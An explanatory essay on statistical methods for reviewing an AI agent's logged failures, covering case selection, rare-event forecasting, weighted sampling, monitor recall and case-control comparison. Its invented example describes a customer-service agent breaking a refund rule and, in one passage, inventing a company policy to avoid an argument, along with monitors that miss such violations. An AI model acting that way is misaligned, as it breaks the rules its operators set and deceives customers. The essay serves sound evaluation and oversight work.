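In *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados* (2011), the Portuguese translation of a 1998 article, Dion argues that Geddes's rule has an important exception for claims about necessary conditions. A condition is *necessary* if the outcome never happens without it. To test whether the agent breaks the refund rule only after a tool error, reviewers should read violations and look for one without a tool error. A single such violation refutes the claim. Harmless episodes with tool errors don't count against it, because the claim is not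 that every tool error leads to a violation.

Dion and Geddes disagree about the sociologist Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions*, which studied the revolutions in France, Russia and China. Skocpol argued that foreign military pressure had contributed to virtually all revolutionary crises. Geddes checked this claim against Latin American countries with similar class and village structures. She found seven cases in which a country lost a war and had no revolution within twenty years. Bolivia had a revolution after a defeat, while Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat.

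The seven defeats are strong evidence against the idea that military threats lead to revolution. But Dion points out that if Skocpol meant only that revolutions need such a threat, those seven cases are irrelevant and only Mexico and Nicaragua matter. Geddes accepted that a looser definition of threat might cover these two, but objected that it would also add dozens of threatened countries without revolutions. Dion replied that those countries would be irrelevant too. Dion finds wording in Skocpol's book that supports either reading. "Tool errors cause our violations" could likewise mean that tool errors lead to violations or that violations need a tool error, and a team should decide which claim it means before choosing what to read.

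A test of necessity may need surprisingly few cases. Dion starts with even odds between two possibilities: the condition is present in every failure, or it is present in only a share *a* of them. If reviewers then read *n* randomly chosen failures and find the condition in all of them, the probability that it is necessary is

1 / (1 + aⁿ)

With *a* at one half, one failure raises the probability from 50% to 67%, four raise it to 94%, and five take it past 95%. But if the condition would be present in 90% of failures anyway, passing 95% takes nearly 30 failures. If the claim also requires the condition in only 95% of failures, it takes more than 50. A few failures are therefore enough only when the rival explanation is very different from the claim. For example, five violations that all follow a tool error are weak evidence against the possibility that only 80% of violations do.

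A condition can also pass this test and be trivial. Every presidential election requires oxygen and follows a graduation ceremony somewhere. Only the oxygen is necessary, and neither explains the election. Similarly, every violation by a customer-service agent follows a message from a customer. Dion recommends defining the condition precisely and choosing failures that differ as much as possible in other ways. For an agent, that would mean choosing violations that involve different tools, customers and kinds of order.

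Monitors create a more serious problem, because Dion's test requires selecting failures independently of the suspected condition, and a monitor may well add points for tool errors. In the invented example, all 50 violations without a tool error could be among the 200 that the monitor missed. A reviewer could then read every flagged violation, find a tool error each time, and wrongly conclude that violations never happen without one. A flagged violation without a tool error would still refute that claim, so a monitor's queue is better for disproving that a condition is necessary than for confirming it.

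In *Testing for Necessary and/or Sufficient Causation*, Seawright (2002) argues that every case in a properly defined population helps to test the claim, not only the failures. In a reanalysis of two well-known studies, sampling from all cases gave greater confidence in the hypothesis than sampling only those with the outcome.

The first row of the table partly supports this. It implies that 50 of the 89,600 episodes without a tool error are violations. A reviewer would have to read about 1,240 of these episodes for an even chance of finding an exception. Reading seven randomly chosen violations would give about the same chance, but to find seven without relying on the monitor, the team would have to read about 1,400 random episodes. Reading only failures saves effort if someone has already collected them without bias, which is seldom true of agent violations.

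### Extreme cases as a starting point

Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, defend extreme cases for a more modest purpose. They measure how extreme a case is by its distance from the average, in standard deviations:

|value − mean| / standard deviation

In their example, countries have democracy scores from −10 to +10, with a mean of 2.76 and a standard deviation of 6.92. Qatar and Saudi Arabia, both at −10, are the most extreme, at 1.84 standard deviations from the mean, so someone interested in types of government might well start with them.

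Seawright and Gerring call this a "purely exploratory method", suitable when researchers do not yet have a specific explanation in mind. They agree that treating an extreme case as representative is a mistake, so they require researchers to compare it with the rest of the population. A reviewer of extreme refund episodes should therefore also know what an ordinary refund looks like. Otherwise, the reviewer may mistake a clumsy apology or a repeated database query for part of the failure when the agent does the same thing every day.

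Geddes would not object to this. She calls studies of cases chosen by outcome "ideal for digging into the details" of how something happens, and objects only to using them to test the theories they suggest. The remaining disagreement is mostly about necessary conditions.

Random selection also works poorly for someone who can read only a few episodes. Seawright and Gerring had a computer draw 500 random samples of five cases each from a population in which a variable ranged from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.5. The sample averages had a standard deviation of 0.128, compared with 0.009 for samples of 1,000 cases. Five random episodes can easily give a misleading picture of the agent, so a reviewer with time for only five may learn more by choosing them for a purpose.

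The worst episodes may not be the best choice even when the goal is discovery. Seawright (2016), in *The Case for Selecting Cases That Are Deviant or Extreme*, used statistical modeling and simulation to compare ways of choosing cases. Cases with an extreme outcome were much less valuable for discovery than methodologists had assumed. Cases that an existing explanation predicts badly, or that have an extreme value of the suspected cause, were better choices.

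If the team suspects tool errors, it could read the episodes with the most tool errors, however they ended. The agent will have recovered in some of these, and comparing those with the violations may be more informative than reading another violation. The team could also look for violations on short, simple orders where nothing had gone wrong beforehand. Seawright's simulations did not involve agents, but the advice takes little effort to try because both kinds of episode are easy to find in a log.

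### Failures that the score cannot see

The highest-scoring episodes are the worst only by what the monitor measures. If the monitor checks refunds but not what the agent tells customers, an agent that invents a company policy to avoid an argument will get an ordinary score, however much harm the lie does.

Reading further down the queue helps little. If the monitor scores the 200 missed violations in the invented example no differently from harmless episodes, they are spread evenly through the other 99,000. Doubling the queue to 2,000 episodes would find only about two more. To find these failures, the team needs a different score or the sample of unflagged episodes that Dubois and colleagues recommend.

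### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Extreme values may also help predict failures worse than any in the sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a test of a few hundred queries to try to forecast how a model would behave over tens of thousands. They relied on each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces the unwanted behavior. A query can have a measurable elicitation probability of 0.1% even if the model has never misbehaved in response to it, so the test contains information about failures before any occur.

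They converted each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

and assumed that, among the highest scores, the share of queries S(ψ) that score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The researchers fitted *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extended the line to rarer queries.

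For example, suppose that one query in 100 has a *p* of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a *p* of at least 1%. −log p then falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the line stays straight, −log p falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast is then about 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, mostly using the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten (one order of magnitude) of the truth. Across all test sizes, from 100 queries upward, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.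 Given that average, the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

The forecast did better in a smaller and more realistic experiment, which counted any answer containing a key term instead of requiring one exact sentence. When a later query produced the behavior more than half the time but no test query had, the forecast predicted this in 75% of cases.

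The researchers acknowledge that ten points are few and that a small test may not reach the extreme part of the distribution. They also drew the test queries and later queries from the same source, whereas real users may change what they ask.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyzed where the errors come from. Chance variation in the top scores tends to make the forecast too high, which fits the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. But the forecast can be too low if extreme scores are more common than a straight line implies, or if later use includes a rare, risky kind of query that the test lacked. For example, a dangerous query that occurs once in a hundred million would probably not appear in a test of a million queries, but would appear about a hundred times in ten billion.

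Schwarzer and Niekum found such errors when they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer to toxic prompts from real users with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, even though they extrapolated from 250 prompts to only 2,050. They argue that a better forecasting formula cannot solve this if common queries carry little information about rare ones. They instead trained models so that their worst failures would be easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial test settings.

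The probability of a harmful answer also depends on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request could change this probability by several orders of magnitude. They therefore consider an estimate for a single query a poor guide to real use, though they were able to forecast average and worst-case harm on new queries from estimates for a whole set of queries.

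Agents are harder to forecast than single answers. A team would have to estimate an elicitation probability by running the same task many times and counting the violations, because a monitor score doesn't measure it. The team could instead use another score that rises steadily as the agent gets closer to a violation, but it would need to check that the top scores follow a line. It would also need to know how many episodes those scores came from, which is 100,000 in the invented example. If someone entered 1,000, the length of the review queue, the calculation would overstate how common every score is by a factor of about a hundred.

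## Estimating how often an agent misbehaves

To estimate the base rate in the invented example, a team needs to know roughly how many violations are among the 99,000 episodes that the monitor did not flag. A random sample of these is enough, as long as the team records how it chose the episodes and weights the results to match. The weighting is simple, but violations are so rare among unflagged episodes that a sample of a few hundred may not contain any.

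### Weighting episodes by their chance of selection

In 1952, Horvitz and Thompson published a general technique for samples in which some items are more likely to be selected than others. Each reviewed episode gets a *sampling weight*, which is one divided by its chance of selection. If a team reads 200 random episodes from the 1,000 that were flagged and 200 from the 99,000 that weren't, each flagged episode it reads had a one in five chance of selection and represents 5 episodes, while each unflagged one represents 495.

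Let yᵢ be 1 if episode *i* is a violation and 0 if it is not, and let qᵢ be its chance of selection. The estimated number of violations is the sum, over the episodes that the team reviewed, of

yᵢ / qᵢ

This works because, if we drew the sample many times, episode *i* would enter the sum in a fraction qᵢ of the draws and add yᵢ / qᵢ each time. Its average contribution would therefore be qᵢ × yᵢ / qᵢ = yᵢ, and these averages add up to the true number of violations. The estimate is thus unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, though the estimate from any one sample may be far off.

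The argument depends only on the chances of selection, so it holds even if the monitor is poor. But it fails for any violation with no chance of selection, because the team can't weight an episode it could never have drawn. So no weighting can turn a queue of the top-scoring episodes into an estimate of the base rate.

A *stratum* is a group of episodes that the team samples at its own rate. With two strata, flagged and unflagged, every episode in a stratum has the same weight, and the estimate simplifies to

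base rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂

where W₁ and W₂ are the shares of all episodes in each stratum, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of reviewed episodes that turned out to be violations. With the true rates from the invented example, this gives 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 0.202%, or 0.3% + 0.2% = 0.5%. Someone who forgot the weights and pooled the two samples of 200 would find about 60 violations in 400 episodes and report a rate of 15%.

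### Dividing 400 reviews

Suppose the team can afford 400 reviews. It could ignore the monitor and draw them all at random, split them evenly between flagged and unflagged episodes, or use some other division. The usual way to compare these plans is by their *standard error*, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth over repeated samples. For two strata with n₁ and n₂ reviews, it is

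√( W₁² p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂² p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

| Plan | Flagged reviews | Unflagged reviews | Violations seen, on average | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 4 | about 396 | 2 | 0.35 |
| Even split | 200 | 200 | 60 | 0.32 |
| Neyman's allocation | 37 | 363 | 12 | 0.25 |

The even split finds thirty times as many violations as the random sample, but its estimate of the base rate is barely better. Almost all of its error comes from the unflagged stratum. Even if the team read every flagged episode and so knew p₁ exactly, the standard error would only fall from 0.32 to 0.31.

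The third plan is named after Jerzy Neyman, whose *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934) is a founding work on stratified sampling. *Neyman Allocation, only exact* (2020) explains that if every observation costs the same, dividing a fixed number of them in proportion to each stratum's size multiplied by its standard deviation gives the most precise estimate. For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.458 for flagged episodes and 0.045 for unflagged ones. The flagged figure is about ten times as large, but there are 99 times as many unflagged episodes, so the unflagged stratum should get nearly ten times as many reviews.

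Under Neyman's plan, most reviews go to episodes that look harmless, because the flagged stratum is only 1% of the total and even a large error about it has little effect on the base rate. If the true rate among flagged episodes were 40% instead of 30%, the base rate would rise by 0.1 percentage points, whereas a true rate of 1% instead of 0.2% among unflagged episodes would raise it by 0.8 points. The monitor is still very useful, because the plan samples flagged episodes at ten times the rate of the others. About 194 reviews divided this way give as precise an estimate as 400 random ones.

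Neyman's rule is slightly circular, because it requires the rates that the team is trying to measure, but a rough guess is good enough. The team would read 51 flagged episodes if it guessed that 0.1% of unflagged episodes were violations, and 18 if it guessed 1%. Zero is the only really bad guess, because the formula would then assign every review to the flagged stratum.

A team can often get a more precise estimate by using more strata. Suppose the monitor's scores are still somewhat informative below the threshold, so that 150 of the 200 missed violations are in the 9,000 episodes with the next-highest scores. Neyman's rule would then allocate 49 reviews to flagged episodes, 124 to this middle group and 227 to the remaining 90,000 episodes. The standard error would drop to 0.19 points.

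Even so, 400 reviews can't measure a rate of 0.5% very precisely. In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, Liu (2019) describes how YouTube estimates the share of videos that break its rules, and advises finding roughly 100 confirmed violations to keep the relative error within 20%. In the invented example, that would mean reading 20,000 random episodes, or roughly 9,000 with Neyman's allocation. Many teams can't read that many, so they need to report the full range of uncertainty in their estimates.

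All of this applies to measuring the base rate. A complete review plan must also serve other purposes, such as finding examples to fix.

### When the unflagged sample contains no violations

Standard errors describe what happens over many samples, but a team usually draws only one. With an even split, the 200 unflagged episodes will contain 0.4 violations on average, which obviously can't happen in any real sample. The table gives the likely results, assuming that the team measures the flagged rate as exactly 30%:

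| Violations among 200 unflagged episodes | Chance of this result | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.80% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.29% |

These estimates average 0.5%, as they should in theory, but none is close to that figure. Most of the time the team will find nothing and report 0.3%, missing two fifths of the violations.

The usual error calculation makes this worse. If the sample contains no unflagged violations, the estimate of p₂ is zero and the second term in the standard error formula disappears. That leaves only the small uncertainty about the flagged stratum, so the team will report a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24% to 0.36%, which looks very precise but excludes the true rate. Neyman's allocation reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a sample of 363 unflagged episodes still has a 48% chance of containing no violations.

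Evaluating driverless cars raises a similar problem. *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the Horvitz-Thompson estimator to measure how often rare events happen to Waymo's cars. The estimate is unbiased, and most of the difficulty is in constructing a reliable confidence interval when events are rare.

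For a sample with no findings at all, there is a simple remedy. If a share *p* of unflagged episodes are violations, the chance that *n* random ones contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, the limit is close to

3 / n

This is the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Some surgeons were claiming zero deaths, or even zero complications, from new kinds of keyhole surgery. The paper credits the formula to the statistician Hanley and advises using it for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can be 95% confident only that the risk of death is below 3%.

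With no violations in 200 unflagged episodes, the upper limit for that stratum is 1.5%, or 1,485 violations among the 99,000 episodes. The team should then report a best estimate of 0.3% for the base rate, and add that the rate could be as high as about 1.8%. To lower the stratum's limit to 0.2%, the team would need 1,500 reviews without a single violation. For this agent, it would probably find about three violations in that many reviews, and could then estimate the stratum's rate instead of only setting a limit on it.

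The rule of three assumes that reviewers notice every violation they read. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, relaxed this assumption when they planned a study of standard tests for agents. They calculated how many transcripts someone must read, without finding a given flaw, to be confident that fewer than 5% have it. For a perfect reader, the rule gives 60. Dividing 60 by the share of flaws a reader catches gives their figures of about 75 for human readers, who catch 80%, and 120 for an automated reader that catches half. If the reviewers in the invented example also miss a fifth of violations, their limit for the unflagged stratum rises from 1.5% to about 1.9%.

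### How much the monitor misses

Reviewers can also use the same sample to evaluate the monitor. Its *precision* is the share of flagged episodes that are violations, which is 30%. Its *recall* (called sensitivity in medical research) is the share of all violations that it flags, which is 300 out of 500, or 60%. Reviewers can measure precision from flagged episodes alone, but to measure recall they also have to look for violations among the unflagged ones.

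Medical researchers ran into this problem because doctors seldom do a biopsy on someone whose scan looks normal. In 1983, Begg and Greenes warned that leaving out people whose disease status nobody checked can seriously bias estimates of how good a test is, an error now called verification bias. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, explain that if doctors decide whom to check purely by the test result, the predictive values (including precision) remain correct, but sensitivity does not.

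An example from Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, shows the size of the bias. Of 500 people who have a scan, 100 have an abnormal result and 400 a normal one. Doctors biopsy 75 of the people with abnormal results and find disease in 50. They biopsy 40 of those with normal results and find disease in 5. Among the people biopsied, the scan catches 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%.

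The Begg and Greenes correction assumes that people with the same scan result are equally likely to have the disease whether or not they had a biopsy. Two thirds of the 100 people with abnormal scans, about 67, would then have the disease, as would an eighth of the 400 with normal scans, or 50. The scan detected 67 of these 117 cases, so its sensitivity is only 57%. This is the same calculation as weighting each person who had a biopsy by one divided by their chance of having one.

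The corrected figure depends heavily on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found two cases of disease instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%; with none, it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. It had found no missed cases, and a single one would have cut the figure to 70%. Another study, of a heart scan, had 32 missed cases, so a few more or fewer would hardly have changed its result of 65%.

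A team that checks 200 unflagged episodes is in a similar position to the cervical cancer researchers. The monitor's true recall is 60%, but the team will estimate it as 100% if it finds no violations, 38% if it finds one, and 23% if it finds two. If it finds none, the rule of three gives a range of 17% to 100% for the recall, so the team has learned very little about what the monitor misses.

The correction also requires the checked episodes to be a random selection from each stratum. If reviewers pick unflagged episodes because a customer complained or something looked odd, they will find more violations than a random sample would contain, and weighting these results will make the monitor seem worse than it is. de Groot and colleagues warn that researchers can't test this assumption because they would need the missing information to do so. With agents, the team can avoid the problem by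 drawing the episodes at random.

Even a random sample doesn't prevent the subtler mistake of checking the two strata in different ways. de Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple test for elbow fractures, in which patients with a positive result were supposed to get an X-ray and the others a follow-up phone call. But 181 patients with a negative result also had an X-ray. When de Groot and colleagues used these to correct the results, they found that a negative result was right less often than the study had reported, and fell short of the desired standard of at least 97%. Reviewers could easily make a similar mistake by reading flagged episodes line by line and skimming the unflagged ones. They should read both with the same care, preferably without knowing which is which.

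Mohl and colleagues ran into most of these problems in practice. They built automated scanners to look for four kinds of flaw in tests of agents, such as answers the agent could look up. For each test, they aimed to have people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts, and they weighted the results using Horvitz and Thompson's method.

People confirmed an ambiguous answer format in 20 of the transcripts they checked. A scanner based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had flagged 14 of these, an unweighted recall of 70%. Weighting lowered the estimate to 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 51%. For failures of the agent's tools, the same scanner had flagged 9 of 10 confirmed cases, and weighting lowered its estimated recall from 90% to 74%, with an interval from 42% to 100%.

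These intervals are wide even though Mohl and colleagues included extra flagged transcripts. They calculated that they needed about 100 confirmed cases to measure recall reasonably well, but found only 10 to 62 for each kind of flaw. If 10% of transcripts had a given flaw, finding 100 cases by random sampling would mean reading about 1,000 transcripts. The reviewers could also see the scanners' output while they judged, which might have made the scanners look better than they were.

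### Testing a monitor on clear-cut cases

Some teams try to avoid all this reading by building a test set. They collect 50 well-known violations and 50 ordinary episodes, run the monitor on all of them, and report how many it gets right. Such a test set can't reveal the base rate, just as Doll and Hill's sample of patients couldn't, and it tends to overstate the monitor's accuracy.

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) measured the effect in medicine in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, using 184 studies of 218 tests. They compared the studies by their *diagnostic odds ratio*, which is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. The ratio was three times as high in studies that tested people known to have the disease and a separate control group as in studies of ordinary patients, with a 95%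 confidence interval of 2.0 to 4.5.

Tripling the diagnostic odds ratio makes a noticeable but not absurd difference. A test that catches 80% of cases and correctly clears 80% of healthy people has a ratio of 16. A test with a ratio of 48 could classify about 87% of each group correctly.

The likely reason is that both groups are too easy to classify. According to *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a course text from the University of California, San Francisco, studies with separate groups tend to include people whose condition is more clear-cut than in ordinary practice, a problem called *spectrum bias*. Doctors also see mild and early disease, and healthy people with worrying symptoms, which are the cases a test is most likely to get wrong.

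Testing a monitor on an agent's most blatant violations overstates how well it detects violations, especially if the monitor itself found them. In the invented example, the monitor would catch all 300 violations it had already flagged and none of the 200 it had missed. The ordinary episodes can also be too easy. Testing the monitor on a routine refund for a missing meal does little to show whether it will wrongly flag a long argument that the agent handled correctly.

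Artificial violations have the same weakness, though they can still be useful for building a monitor. Mohl and colleagues had so few natural examples that they created some by altering tasks. They used these to develop their scanners but used only natural transcripts in the final evaluation. A team could likewise use its collection of famous failures to develop a monitor and exclude them from the final evaluation.

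### Weighted sampling at Pinterest

Social media companies have faced a similar problem for years, with far more items to sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run every day for over a year. The system estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks a given rule, so an image with a million views counts for much more than one with none. A company with a refund agent could similarly estimate the share of refunded dollars that went to refunds that broke the rule.

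Pinterest doesn't divide its content into flagged and unflagged strata. Each item has its own chance of selection, in proportion to

views × (s^γ + ε)

where *s* is a risk score from an automated model, γ sets how strongly the score matters, and ε is a small positive number. The purpose of ε is to leave every item some chance of selection, including those with very low scores. The system then divides each result by the item's chance of selection, as Horvitz and Thompson did. With γ set to 1, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

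Raising γ further finds even more violations, but it can eventually widen the confidence interval. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, 0.5% of items were violations. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by roughly another 15%. But with γ at 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ at 1.

This happens because a higher γ makes violations with low scores very unlikely to enter the sample but gives them very large weights when they do. If two equally popular items have scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the second has nine times the weight of the first when γ is 1, and more than 6,500 times the weight when γ is 4. One such violation can then dominate the estimate. This is a more severe form of the problem caused by a single violation among 200 unflagged episodes.

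To catch this early, Pinterest tracks the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If all the weights are equal, it is the number of items. For the even split of 400 reviews in the invented example, it is only 204. It is a rough guide, since the even split still gave a slightly better estimate than 400 random reviews. Pinterest therefore also tracks how many violations each sample contains.

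Dobi and colleagues also tested what happens when the risk model gets worse at telling violations from harmless items. The estimates remained almost exactly right on average, but the intervals became 27% wider after a moderate decline and 63% wider after a severe one. This supports the point that a poor monitor makes a weighted estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

That result depends on correct labels. In *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, a master's thesis by Leipus (2026), targeted sampling sometimes caused considerable bias in simulations that combined imperfect classifiers with imperfect human moderators. Dobi and colleagues changed only the risk scores, not the labels, which may explain the difference.

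Wrong labels matter so much because harmless items are so common. If reviewers recognize a share *r* of violations and wrongly label a share *f* of harmless items as violations, a true rate θ will appear as

rθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose reviewers in the invented example catch every violation but wrongly flag 0.2% of harmless episodes. They would add about 199 false violations to the 500 real ones, making the base rate appear to be 0.7%. If the true rate were 0.1%, an error rate of 0.1% would make about half of the flagged violations false. By contrast, a reviewer who misses 10% of violations lowers the estimate by only a tenth.

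At Pinterest, a large language model labels the sampled items, and people check a random subset of its labels. If the system reports a sudden change, experts recheck the violations that affect the estimate most. A small team should recheck violations too. In a sample of 200 unflagged episodes, one episode wrongly labeled a violation raises the estimated base rate by half a percentage point, so a second person should read every apparent violation. The second reader should also get some episodes that the first one passed, because rechecking only apparent violations would correct false alarms but not missed violations.

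Pinterest's experience with the method is encouraging, but it suggests the method may be expensive. In the examples Dobi and colleagues give, the system labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each rule. They also found that these estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is another reason not to rely on complaints to judge how common a problem is.

### How many reviews an automated judge can save

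A team that can't read thousands of episodes might ask a language model to judge them all, and use people only to correct it. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, worked out how much human reading this saves. The judge rates all N items, and people rate a random sample of *n* of them. The estimate starts with the average rating that one would predict from the judge's ratings, and then adds the weighted average of the differences between the human ratings and those predictions:

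(1/N) × [ sum of all predictions + sum over human-rated items of (human rating − prediction) / q ]

where *q* is again an item's chance of selection. If the judge is too harsh, the human ratings will on average be lower than the predictions, and the second sum will pull the estimate back down. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the judge is bad, because the team itself controls who gets a human review.

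The saving depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings can predict. If the team would have needed n* human reviews without a judge, it now needs the *n* that satisfies

N / n* = 1 + (N/n − 1)(1 − R²)

Kim gives the example of a study that would need 200 human reviews without a judge. With an R² of 0.70 and 2,000 ratings from the judge, 65 human reviews are enough. More judge ratings would help very little, because the number of human reviews can't fall below the original 200 multiplied by (1 − R²), which is 60. Even if the judge rates every episode, human reviews are still needed unless the judge predicts them perfectly.

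An R² of 0.70 is a lot to expect for rare violations. In the invented example, the R² between the monitor's flags and the true violations is only 0.18, so a team that would otherwise read 400 random episodes could get the same precision from about 330. The 700 false alarms and 200 missed violations account for most of the variation the flags fail to predict.

The team can save more reviews by having people read more items where the judge is less reliable. Kim considers two groups of 500 items, with an R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. To match 200 ordinary human reviews, the best plan uses 33 reviews in the first group and 61 in the second. In Kim's examples, however, this saves at most 12.9% compared with sampling both groups at the same rate.

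When violations are rare, an uneven division can reduce the number of reviews much more. Kim's formula treats human ratings as equally variable in both groups, but in the invented example, ratings of flagged episodes are ten times as variable as those of unflagged ones. Neyman's allocation accounts for this difference and reduces the 330 reviews to about 194.

Kim's method needs an estimate of R² before the study begins, usually from a small pilot. If the pilot happens to include no unflagged violations, the monitor will look better than it is, with an apparent R² of about 0.30 instead of 0.18. The team would then plan for about 280 random reviews when it needs 330. So it is safer to assume that the monitor misses some violations, even if nobody has found one yet.

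## Finding causes by comparing failures with ordinary episodes

A team that has measured how often its agent breaks the refund rule will usually want to know why. It might start by reading the violations and listing what they have in common. Suppose the team in the invented example has found all 500 violations, including the 200 the monitor missed, and notes what happened earlier in each episode. In 400 episodes, someone had told the agent the matter was urgent. In 300, a tool had returned an error (this replaces the earlier figure of 450). In 50, the agent had come across a password or access key it should not have been able to see.

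Going by this list, urgency is the main problem and exposed credentials hardly matter. But the team doesn't yet know how common these conditions are when nothing goes wrong. It therefore draws 500 of the other 99,500 episodes at random and looks for the same three conditions:

| Condition | Share of violations | Share of other episodes | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent instruction | 80% | 80% | 1 |
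| Earlier tool error | 60% | 40% | 2.25 |
| Exposed credentials | 10% | 1% | 11 |

Comparing the violations with other episodes reverses the order of the two factors. Urgent instructions are common in violations only because they are common in all episodes, while exposed credentials are ten times as common in violations as in other episodes.

### Cases, controls and odds

This is a case-control study, the design Doll and Hill used to study the link between smoking and lung cancer. A *case* is an episode with the failure under study, and a *control* is an episode without it that the team draws for comparison. An *exposure* is a condition that was present before the outcome and might have contributed to it.

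A long failed episode contains many signs of trouble that are results of the failure, so a search for causes has to look at what came before it. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs in which coding agents attempted command-line tasks, 1,184 of them unsuccessfully. By step 7, half of the failed runs contained the error that decided the outcome, but it took until about step 16 for half of them to show any visible sign of it. Someone who lists what failed runs have in common could easily pick out retries and error messages that came after the decisive error.

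The odds of an exposure are the share of episodes with it divided by the share without it. For tool errors, the odds are 60/40, or 1.5, among the violations and 40/60, or 0.67, among the controls. Dividing the first number by the second gives the *odds ratio*, 2.25. A ratio of 1 means the exposure is equally common in both groups.

Urgent instructions could still contribute to violations. They could make violations more likely after a tool error and less likely otherwise, so that the effects cancel out overall. The comparison also can't detect a cause that all the episodes share. If a badly worded sentence in the agent's standing instructions contributes to every violation, it will be present in every case and every control. The team would have to change the sentence to find out whether it contributes.

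### Why the odds ratio survives outcome-based sampling

As in the mammogram experiments, sampling by outcome distorts many of the percentages in the team's sample. The odds ratio is an exception. To see why, let four letters stand for the numbers of episodes in the full log:

| | Violations | Other episodes |
|---|---|---|
| With the exposure | a | c |
| Without the exposure | b | d |

The odds of exposure are a/b among violations and c/d among other episodes, so the odds ratio is ad/bc. Now suppose the team reads a random fraction f₁ of the violations and a random fraction f₀ of the other episodes. It will find about f₁a and f₁b violations, and about f₀c and f₀d other episodes. The odds ratio in the sample is then

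(f₁a × f₀d) / (f₁b × f₀c) = ad / bc

Each fraction appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so both cancel. In the example, f₁ is 1 and f₀ is 1/199, but any other fractions would give the same ratio, apart from chance variation.

The same number, ad/bc, also equals a/c divided by b/d, which is the odds of a violation with the exposure divided by the odds without it. The team wants to know how much a tool error raises the odds of a violation, and it can find out by measuring how much more common tool errors are among the violations.

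Ordinary percentages don't have this property, as the figures for tool errors show:

| | All 100,000 episodes | Sample of 500 violations and 500 others |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate after a tool error | 0.75% | 60% |
| Violation rate without one | 0.33% | 40% |
| First rate divided by the second | 2.24 | 1.5 |
| Odds ratio | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The sample also distorts the ratio of the two rates, especially for exposed credentials. The violation rate is actually 10.5 times as high with exposed credentials as without them, but only 1.9 times as high in the sample.

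The fractions cancel only if the exposure doesn't affect which violations or other episodes the team selects. If the monitor is more likely to flag a violation after a tool error and the team reads only flagged violations, a and b no longer have the same fraction, and the ratio will be too high.

Most people want to know the relative risk, which is how many times as likely the disease is with the exposure as without it. In 1951, the American statistician Jerome Cornfield showed that the odds ratio is close to the relative risk when the disease is rare, so researchers can estimate the relative risk from a study of hospital patients without following a whole population. He also showed that someone who knows from another source how common the disease is overall can work out the actual risk for people with and without the exposure.

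Violations in the invented example are rare enough that the odds ratios of 2.25 and 11 are close to the relative risks of 2.24 and 10.5. Failures in tests of agents are often not rare. About 66% of the runs that Zhao and colleagues studied ended in failure. If an exposure were present in 60% of those failures and 40% of the successes, the odds ratio would again be 2.25. But the failure rate would be 74% with the exposure and 56% without it, which is only 1.3 times as high, so a team that reported runs with the exposure as "2.25 times as likely to fail" would be exaggerating the difference.

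### Several exposures at once

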